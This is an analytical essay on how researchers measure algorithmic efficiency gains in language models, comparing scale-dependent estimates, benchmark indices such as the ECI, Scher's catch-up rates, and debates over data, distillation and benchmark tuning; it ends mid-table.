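Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for people who train small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved efficiency by only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. Developers with large budgets became thousands of times more efficient using mostly the same inventions.

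However, a developer with much less compute than its rivals can still train at a scale where these gains are large. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes the difference to a set of algorithmic improvements, the most important of which work best at scale.

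### Exponential progress, or none

Suppose a developer trains larger Transformers every year, all with the same mixture-of-experts design, which saves computation by passing each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues compare these models with two reference algorithms. Relative to LSTMs, the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year, because Transformers improve more than LSTMs as training compute increases. Relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the gain is always 2×, so its growth rate is zero.

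Both measurements describe the same models correctly. The 63% is useful to someone who wants to know how badly LSTMs would do today, but it doesn't show whether researchers are still finding better algorithms. Progress measured from an old reference algorithm could look rapid for decades after researchers stopped finding them.

The rate of zero in this example depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models save 2× at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two analyses in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute. The advantage is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one analysis and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If either is right, the gain over dense Transformers would rise with compute instead of staying at 2×. The argument would still hold, because the developer could use last year's mixture-of-experts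 design as the reference, and the gain over that design would be 1× every year.

Forethought also uses the first version of the paper to separate the effect of scale from that of invention. If compute grows as it did historically, efficiency rises 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rises only 155×, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain still comes from the switch to the Transformer.

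| Reference algorithm | Compute | Total gain | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9× | 2012–2023 | 1.2× |
| LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360× | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| LSTM (Forethought) | Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 155× | 2017–2025 | 1.9× |
| LSTM (Forethought) | Growing to 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 21,400× | 2017–2025 | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 recipe (Patel and Han) | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7× | 2019–2025 | 1.2× |

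The annual rate also depends on the date assigned to the reference algorithm. Forethought counts from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, but Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012. Counted from 2012, the 21,400× gain is only 2.2× a year and the 155× gain is 1.5×. Counting from 2017 treats the Transformer's whole advantage over the LSTM as progress made since then, while counting from 2012 spreads it over five more years, during which LSTM users did not benefit from it.

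### How far the evidence reaches

Ho accepts much of this argument, including its implications for his own estimates, but he doesn't regard it as settled. In his essay for Epoch AI, he objects that the experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTMs below 10¹⁷, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The slopes might change between those scales. The revised total extends only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, still about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs.

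Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the 2023 total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or about 1.8× to 2.6× a year. When they kept the coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range seems fairer, because fixing the coefficients also changes the losses in the range they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case.

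This partly answers Ho. The total is too uncertain to quote 3,360× as a measurement. The point about reference algorithms requires much weaker assumptions, since it holds whenever two slopes differ at the scales developers use.

The LSTM's slope may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found few earlier studies of how LSTMs scale, and they concede that extensive tuning at every size might improve the results. Better tuning did help SGD, an older rule for updating a network's weights. Researchers long thought it was much worse than newer rules for training Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. The Transformer's slope has better support, because Porian and colleagues found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokenizer.

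The earlier evidence on slopes is mixed. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in slope among several translation models, including hybrids of the two designs, as training data increased. The new experiments also used sequences of only 128 tokens, which may make the Transformer's advantage look too small.

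Ho also objects that the paper tests only a few innovations. Gundlach and colleagues reply that reversing four at once only lowered the Transformer's exponent from 0.093 to 0.089, so none of the four is likely to matter much more at scale. This only partly reassures me, because if that small difference is real, the gain from the four changes would double over a ten-million-fold increase in compute. The evidence on mixture-of-experts models points the same way, which is why Forethought thinks the paper may understate its own case.

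For some methods, f(C) falls as compute grows, so small experiments exaggerate their value. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at small compute budgets but becomes counterproductive at large ones.

The largest omission from Gundlach and colleagues' study is post-training. They cover innovations only up to 2023 and measure only the efficiency of initial training, so their results can't show whether reasoning models follow the same pattern. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models level off at lower scores. But no published experiment measures f(C) for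 this kind of training. Ho points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms alone don't explain well. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

Even if the scaling results are right, they don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that researchers developed such algorithms because they expected budgets to keep rising. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Since few of the best-funded researchers had been trying to raise the rate of progress at fixed compute, the past rate would then underestimate the future one.

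## Benchmark indices as the measure of performance

Prediction loss misses most of what post-training adds, so an efficiency rate that covers reasoning models needs another measure of performance. Benchmark scores are the obvious choice, but a single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho and colleagues use these examples in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and point out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't measure further progress.

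An index combines many benchmarks, so harder tests can still measure progress after models have mastered the easier ones. Researchers have used two indices to measure algorithmic efficiency. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates how hard each benchmark is and places all models on one scale. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages about ten benchmarks, which the firm replaces as they saturate. Estimates based on the ECI method centre on a gain of 6× per year, while those based on the Artificial Analysis index range from 16× to 60×.

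### Joining benchmarks of different difficulty

The ECI uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which predicts every score from three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

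The equation also shows why benchmarks saturate. In data from 2023 onwards, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and the best model scores 10%. If capability keeps rising at that rate, the best score will be 50% after one year, 90% after two and 99% after three, with almost no gain after that, even though capability rises by the same amount each year. A benchmark with a smaller slope saturates more slowly and, as Epoch AI notes, can separate models over a wider range.

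Researchers observe only the scores, so Ho and colleagues estimated all three sets of numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested only on an easy benchmark and the other only on a hard one, models tested on both show how much harder the second is. Because these comparisons depend on such overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores.

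The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI is the same scale, stretched and shifted so that GPT-5 is at about 150.

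The method works worst for the newest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat, so it is hard to estimate how much better a model would need to be to score well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

### From capability to a yearly gain

The index uses no information about dates or training compute. To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues added a second equation:

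C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k measures how much capability additional compute buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If an old and a new model have equal capability, then

k × ln(F_old) + b_old = k × ln(F_new) + b_new

which rearranges to

F_old ÷ F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) ÷ k)

If b rises by Δb in a year, the yearly gain is therefore exp(Δb ÷ k).

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They had enough data for three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. With k fixed, they calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models, leaving out those distilled from stronger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year:

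yearly gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 5.9

This is the sixfold estimate. It implies that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 4.7 months. The result changes a good deal if k comes from one family instead of all three:

| Family used for k | k | Δb per year | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10×) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10×) |
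| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50×) |

The largest k is only 1.7 times the smallest, but the gains differ by a factor of five. The reason is that k affects the result twice. A smaller k gives bigger budgets less credit for the rise in capability, so Δb is larger, and then Δb is divided by a smaller number. Substituting b = C − k × ln(F) makes this easier to see:

yearly gain = exp(ΔC ÷ k) ÷ yearly growth in compute

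Capability at the frontier rose 0.55 units a year, and training compute for notable models grew about 4.1× a year. With those figures, the formula gives 3.8× for the Llama 2 value of k, 6.4× for the average and 24× for the Llama 3.1 value, close to the published results. The rows therefore differ almost entirely because they use different estimates of how much capability improves with additional compute.

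Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from every model with a known amount of compute, which gave a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7× (1.1–6.5×). This gain is probably too low because, as in their 2024 study, algorithms improved while compute grew, so the fit attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. Adding release dates to the regression raised the estimate to 20× (7–40×). A sixfold yearly gain is a reasonable central value, but the index data alone don't rule out the older threefold rate.

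The calculation also depends on the spacing of the capability scale. Stretching the whole scale evenly would change Δb and k by the same factor and leave the gain unchanged, but stretching some parts more than others would change the gain. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. Ho and colleagues found that replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted scores about equally well, so the benchmark data don't show which spacing is right.

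### Scher's catch-up estimate

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoids k. Scher took capability scores from version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index and training compute from Epoch AI's database. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he kept the first model to reach it and every later model that used less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope is the catch-up rate at that threshold.

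| Index threshold | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× |

The median is 16×. Scher also calculated a weighted mean of the logarithms, which gave 57×, and he rounds this to 60×. He describes the weights as subjective and gave the top three thresholds a weight of zero.

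The higher figure depends heavily on the row for the threshold of 45, without which the same weights give about 25×. The line for that threshold covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold with much less compute. Scher says that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week.

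He checked the trend against two models from one developer, Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About 7.5 months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher on the index after training with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, equivalent to about 46× a year. This is a more natural comparison than Grok 3 with Claude, although only the newer Qwen model reasons at length before answering.

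Scher expected a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. His central estimate is much lower than his title suggests, and the lower end of the interval is below the 3× rate he had previously believed.

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method with ECI scores in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability and found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable because so few models determined each trend. Scher finds this unconvincing, since their preferred estimate takes k from only 12 Llama models. His criticism is fair, because that estimate is sensitive to k, which is poorly measured. But this doesn't make his own method more precise, since its results are sensitive to which model happened to reach a threshold first.

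### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, replied that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the results. He said their developers had made up for poor algorithms with a great deal of compute, so later developers could easily match them with less. He thought there should be separate estimates for catching up with such models and for catching up with the GPT, Claude or Gemini series.

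Scher had already recalculated each line after leaving out one model at a time. Llama 3.1-405B wasn't the most influential model on the only line it started, and without Grok 3 the rate at the threshold of 45 was still about 3,300×. In response to Shah, he removed both models from the whole analysis. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. Shah then withdrew the claim that these two models were the main cause. He still thought the fall in the weighted mean was large for the removal of two models, and preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

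His second objection, which he did not withdraw, was that the results vary too much for the method to be reliable. When Scher used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI labels as confident, the rates ranged from 1.15× to about 19,400×. When he included every estimate, one threshold gave a rate with 17 digits. Scher answered that he wasn't confident in any particular number, but that most were higher than the threefold rate he had started with.

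The median also shifts when only two models change, from 13× with only confident compute estimates to 70× with all estimates. The weighted mean moves less, from 47× to 55×, but only because Scher gave no weight to the thresholds with the most extreme results.

Shah also argued that even a precise version of this estimate would be too high, because developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Ho and colleagues tested for the first in their own data by comparing capabilities estimated from benchmarks that leading developers report with capabilities estimated from benchmarks that the developers don't report. Models looked only 0.12 units better on the reported benchmarks, a difference that chance could explain. If the difference is real, though, it corresponds to about a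 factor of two in compute when k is 0.168, so even mild tuning to benchmarks could noticeably raise a measured efficiency gain.

Shah and Scher disagreed more about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of getting a given result, but that reasoning models weaken the connection because they use so much compute when they answer. Scher counted reasoning training as algorithmic progress, like the switch to the Transformer. Which view is right depends on whether one is measuring the cost of training a model or the cost of using it.

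By the end, Shah and Scher held similar views. Shah agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of the rate of catching up, and Scher's main claim was that the rate is much higher.

### A forecast on a changing index

To make his view testable, Scher predicted the least training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Shah made his own prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

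| Forecaster | Compute for a score of 65 | 80% interval | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× |

Neither forecast can now be scored as written, because Artificial Analysis retired version 3.0 within weeks of Scher's post, and a score of 65 represents a different level of performance on version 4.0. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* attributes the change to saturation and reports that the best models fell from 73 points on the old version to 50 or below on the new one. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the best model with open weights was GLM-4.7, with 42 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that defined the threshold, also has open weights, so it could have scored no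 more than 42 on the new version.

The index kept changing. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows what happened to the ten tests that Scher had used:

| Version | Date | Tests removed or replaced | Original tests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | 7 |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | 4 |
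| 4.2 | September 2026 | GPQA Diamond | 3 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam | 0 |

On the day of the deadline, three of the original ten benchmarks remained, one in revised form. The firm had also replaced the AI model that grades answers on two of the three.

Taken literally, the forecast probably referred to a model that did not exist. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the leading model in early August, Claude Opus 5, 63 points. In September the firm added harder tests, including GDP.pdf, which consists of questions about long professional documents. It reported then that the best model scored only 33.2% on GDP.pdf.

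One could instead rerun the ten old tests, with their original graders, on the small models of 2026. This would preserve Scher's definition of performance. But developers have had another year to train on similar questions, and Shah's concern about leaked questions would be more serious.

Another option is to replace the score of 65 with whatever DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores on the newer index. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small model, had reached 52 points, only one fewer than two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. That is well above the January limit of 42, although the two figures come from different versions of the index. Qwen 3.8 27B had therefore probably overtaken DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by the deadline, but the forecast was about training compute. If Alibaba trained this model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, the usual formula of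 6 × parameters × tokens gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be outside both intervals, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used only 1.3 times as much. This doesn't refute either forecast, though, because a still smaller model might also have matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

Using the newer index would also change what is being measured. In June, Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. Developers were training for such work much more in 2026 than before, so the newer models have an advantage that the old index would have shown less clearly. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as well as from the models. Only 15 of the 110 models in his collection had a version 5.0 total by 2 November, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods on the newest version.

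Scher had expected the tests to change and didn't mind. He distinguished between the compute needed to match today's models on the tasks people will care about in a year and the compute needed to match them on today's tasks. The first is more useful for predicting what small developers will be able to do, but only the second gives a catch-up rate in the usual sense.

The ECI handles new benchmarks better than an index that averages scores, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty. Adding a hard test therefore doesn't automatically lower every model's estimated capability. But the new test can still favour one kind of skill, and the result then depends on whether a single number can represent a model's ability.

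### Whether ability is one number

Good evidence supports treating performance as one number, at least when comparing AI models with each other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model that does well at coding usually does well at mathematics too. However, Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations rise when a benchmark covers models from many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. A high correlation over a decade therefore does not rule out large differences between models released in the same month.

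A single capability score does not fully predict how a model performs on each benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues found that their equation, which uses such a score, explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The errors differ by developer, which suggests that Anthropic and Google were aiming for different skills.

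Greg Burnham examined the same pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so he interprets it as general capability. The second was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to computer-use and office-work tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. He called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

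Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Either would produce similar benchmark scores. He regards Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

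If one underlying ability drives benchmark scores, an algorithm that raises the index should also help on tasks outside it. If developers have to improve each skill separately, the index measures progress on the skills they chose to work on, and efficiency may be improving much more slowly on others.

Statistical tests haven't settled how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two 2023 studies of language models, one of which found three factors and the other only one. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) replaces the single capability score with four, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks carried out with tools, and older question-answering tests. The four scores predicted results left out of the fit much better than a single score did.

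That comparison included humans, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both groups. The data are also sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available. Repeated runs gave different results for the four abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a newer model in a series is usually better than its predecessor. The case against a single number is therefore strong for comparing AI with people, which forecasts of AGI require, but weaker for comparing AI models with each other.

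The choice of benchmarks also determines which abilities count most. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Mathematics and software tests make up nearly half of the total weight of the 12 benchmarks that Burnham lists as having the largest weights in his first component. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty also gives it about double the weight, although the questions haven't changed. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. This shows that no small group of tests creates the trend, but random samples from a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way.

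An invented example shows how much the weighting could matter. Suppose better algorithms raise capability at fixed compute by 0.4 units a year on mathematics and coding and by 0.1 on everything else, with k at 0.168 for both. The yearly efficiency gain is then 10.8× for mathematics and coding and 1.8× for the rest. An index that gives mathematics and coding two-thirds of the weight rises by 0.3 units, which is a 6× gain. If they have one-third of the weight, the index rises by 0.2 units for the same models, which is a 3.3× gain.

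## Whether better data, distillation and post-training count

Developers can raise a model's mathematics scores by training it on more and better mathematics, without changing how it learns. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends largely on the performance measure. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Training a model on solved problems makes it only slightly better at predicting Wikipedia, but may raise its benchmark scores a great deal. An estimate based on an index of benchmark scores therefore includes the effect of better data, even if nobody set out to measure it.

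Researchers also have to decide whether to include gains from better data in the total. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to 3× for better data selection but judged them too uncertain to count in their total of 3,360×. Including the full 3× would raise that to about 10,000×, or 2.3× a year instead of 2.1×.

### Millidge's case for data

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters usually attribute to algorithms whatever progress compute doesn't explain, and Millidge would separate data from that remainder. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Llama 2 can probably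 still recall more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

He also thinks a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so it is easy to credit scale with gains that came from the data.

Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence for his view, but spending on data gives it some indirect support. Ho notes in his essay for Epoch AI that the data company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending shows that developers think data is valuable, but it doesn't give an efficiency factor. Millidge suggests testing his view directly by training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on each year's data, with equal compute. Patel and Han's comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP is the closest to this test. It supports his view, since six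 years of better training recipes gave a gain of only 3.7×.

Ho finds the argument plausible for another reason. He guesses that efficiency improves by about 10× a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. To him, the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. But he isn't sure that data explains the rest, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

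### Three similar rates

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that three published rates describe different things, although they seem to confirm each other. The rates are Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure from a separate study by Gundlach and others on the price of running models.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Byrnes's explanation |
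|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | Transformers gain more over LSTMs as training runs grow |
| Amodei | 6 months | Some real gains, plus tuning to new hardware that he may count twice |
| Gundlach and others, on prices | 7½ months | Developers distil ever better models into small ones |

Byrnes believes the third rate but thinks the first two are misleading. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and the switch to Chinchilla's rule, have improved training efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 1.3× a year. He allows 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 1.5× for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for tricks they didn't test. He treats methods for handling long documents separately because he doesn't know how to quantify them.

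These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had left out. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations are important but fall outside their study, which ends in mid-2023. The 2× allowance is therefore the weakest part of Byrnes's estimate.

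Amodei's figure comes from a 2025 essay, which uses "compute multipliers" to mean improvements that let a developer reach the same result for less money. He wrote that companies regularly find small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. He recalled that his team estimated the rate of improvement at 1.68× a year in 2020, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image classifiers. He guessed that the rate was now "~4x/year".

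Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000× over the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers, and he can't find improvements that add up to that much. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then gets back to 60%. Amodei might call the recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But the company uses its chips no better than before, and anyone who tracks the growth in compute has already counted the new chips.

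A commenter fairly objected that Amodei was guessing the current rate, not the average over seven years. If the yearly gain rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× over that time, the total would be about 790×, well below 3,000× but still far above Byrnes's 10×.

A simpler possible explanation is that Amodei's 4× includes gains from new hardware. He wrote that new hardware has the same effect as a compute multiplier, and that the 2020 estimate left hardware out. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI figure of 30% a year for the growth in computation per dollar. Removing that growth from Amodei's figure leaves about 3.1× (4 ÷ 1.3).

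It's also unclear whether Amodei meant to include better data. Another commenter assumed he did, quoting the policy writer Dean Ball, who reads the term to include data. Byrnes replied that Amodei's examples are changes to the model's design and ways of running it more efficiently. Amodei discusses reinforcement learning separately in the essay, so his 4× probably excludes it. A forecaster who multiplies 4× by another factor for cheaper chips or better data may count the same gains twice.

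### Whether synthetic data is an algorithm

Byrnes put reinforcement learning and training on human preferences among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. A commenter disagreed, because a small model with this training can match a larger model without it, which is all that a compute-equivalent gain requires. The commenter also wanted to count synthetic data as an algorithmic improvement. AlphaGo Zero's training data came from games it played against itself, but nobody would call its success an improvement in data collection.

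Byrnes answered that he hadn't meant to play down these methods. He was asking whether they explain Ho and colleagues' rate or Amodei's, and he thinks they explain neither.

The commenter's stronger objection is that some gains can't be divided between data and method. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems needs both the method and a supply of problems with checkable answers, and the problems would be of little use without the method. Suppose that either one alone leaves efficiency unchanged but the two together improve it 10×. Whichever came second would seem to add the whole 10×. No experiment could determine what share is due to data, so a single combined figure makes more sense than a split for gains of this kind.

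The effects of better data and better algorithms can rarely be separated using public models, even where this is possible in principle. The commenter who had listed the DeepSeek and Kimi techniques noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched the HellaSwag scores of two 2023 model families with roughly a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. But as Byrnes replied, Gopher's training collection also contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either difference could explain the result.

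### Dividing up nanochat's 600×

Nanochat, which cut the cost of matching GPT-2 from about $43,000 to $73, is a good case for trying out different definitions. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data but doesn't say how much each contributed.

Byrnes suggests 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware, and 8× from data. The yearly rate over seven years then depends on which of these factors one includes:

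| What counts as progress | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.3× |
| Learning algorithms and data | 40× | 1.7× |
| The above and tuned software | 100× | 1.9× |
| The above and cheaper hardware | 600× | 2.5× |

Byrnes offered this split only as a plausibility check. His factors multiply to exactly 600, so if he underestimated one of the others, the share for data must shrink. There are still good reasons to think data matters here. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu. According to the nanochat documentation on Mintlify, the tests behind the CORE score include science and general knowledge questions. Educational pages are useful training data for those questions.

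A later record measures the effect of data more cleanly, because the leaderboard lists only one change for it. In March 2026, a contributor replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, so better data alone seems to have made training 1.37 times faster. By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, which summarises software projects. At Karpathy's price of $24 an hour for eight chips, a run of that length would cost about $40.

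### Training on the test task

Some of the gain from better data may come from practice with the kinds of questions in a benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much this practice affects comparisons between older and newer models. It includes adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data and choosing the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. Neither breaks any rule, unlike cheating with leaked questions.

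They tested 56 models that had not gone through a separate fine-tuning stage, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

The score from random guessing is r, C is training compute, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The term θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which an efficiency study would attribute to better algorithms and data.

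The newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. This took very little compute compared with the original training. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so both advantages shrank to half a point, which chance could explain.

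The researchers also created the advantage on purpose by giving the practice material only to copies of the older models. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference.

Changing the format of a test had a similar effect. Evaluators usually score ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The alternative, as in MMLU, is to list the options and ask the model to pick one.

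| Test | Gap between newer and older models, likeliest continuation | Gap, listed options | Gap, listed options after equal practice |
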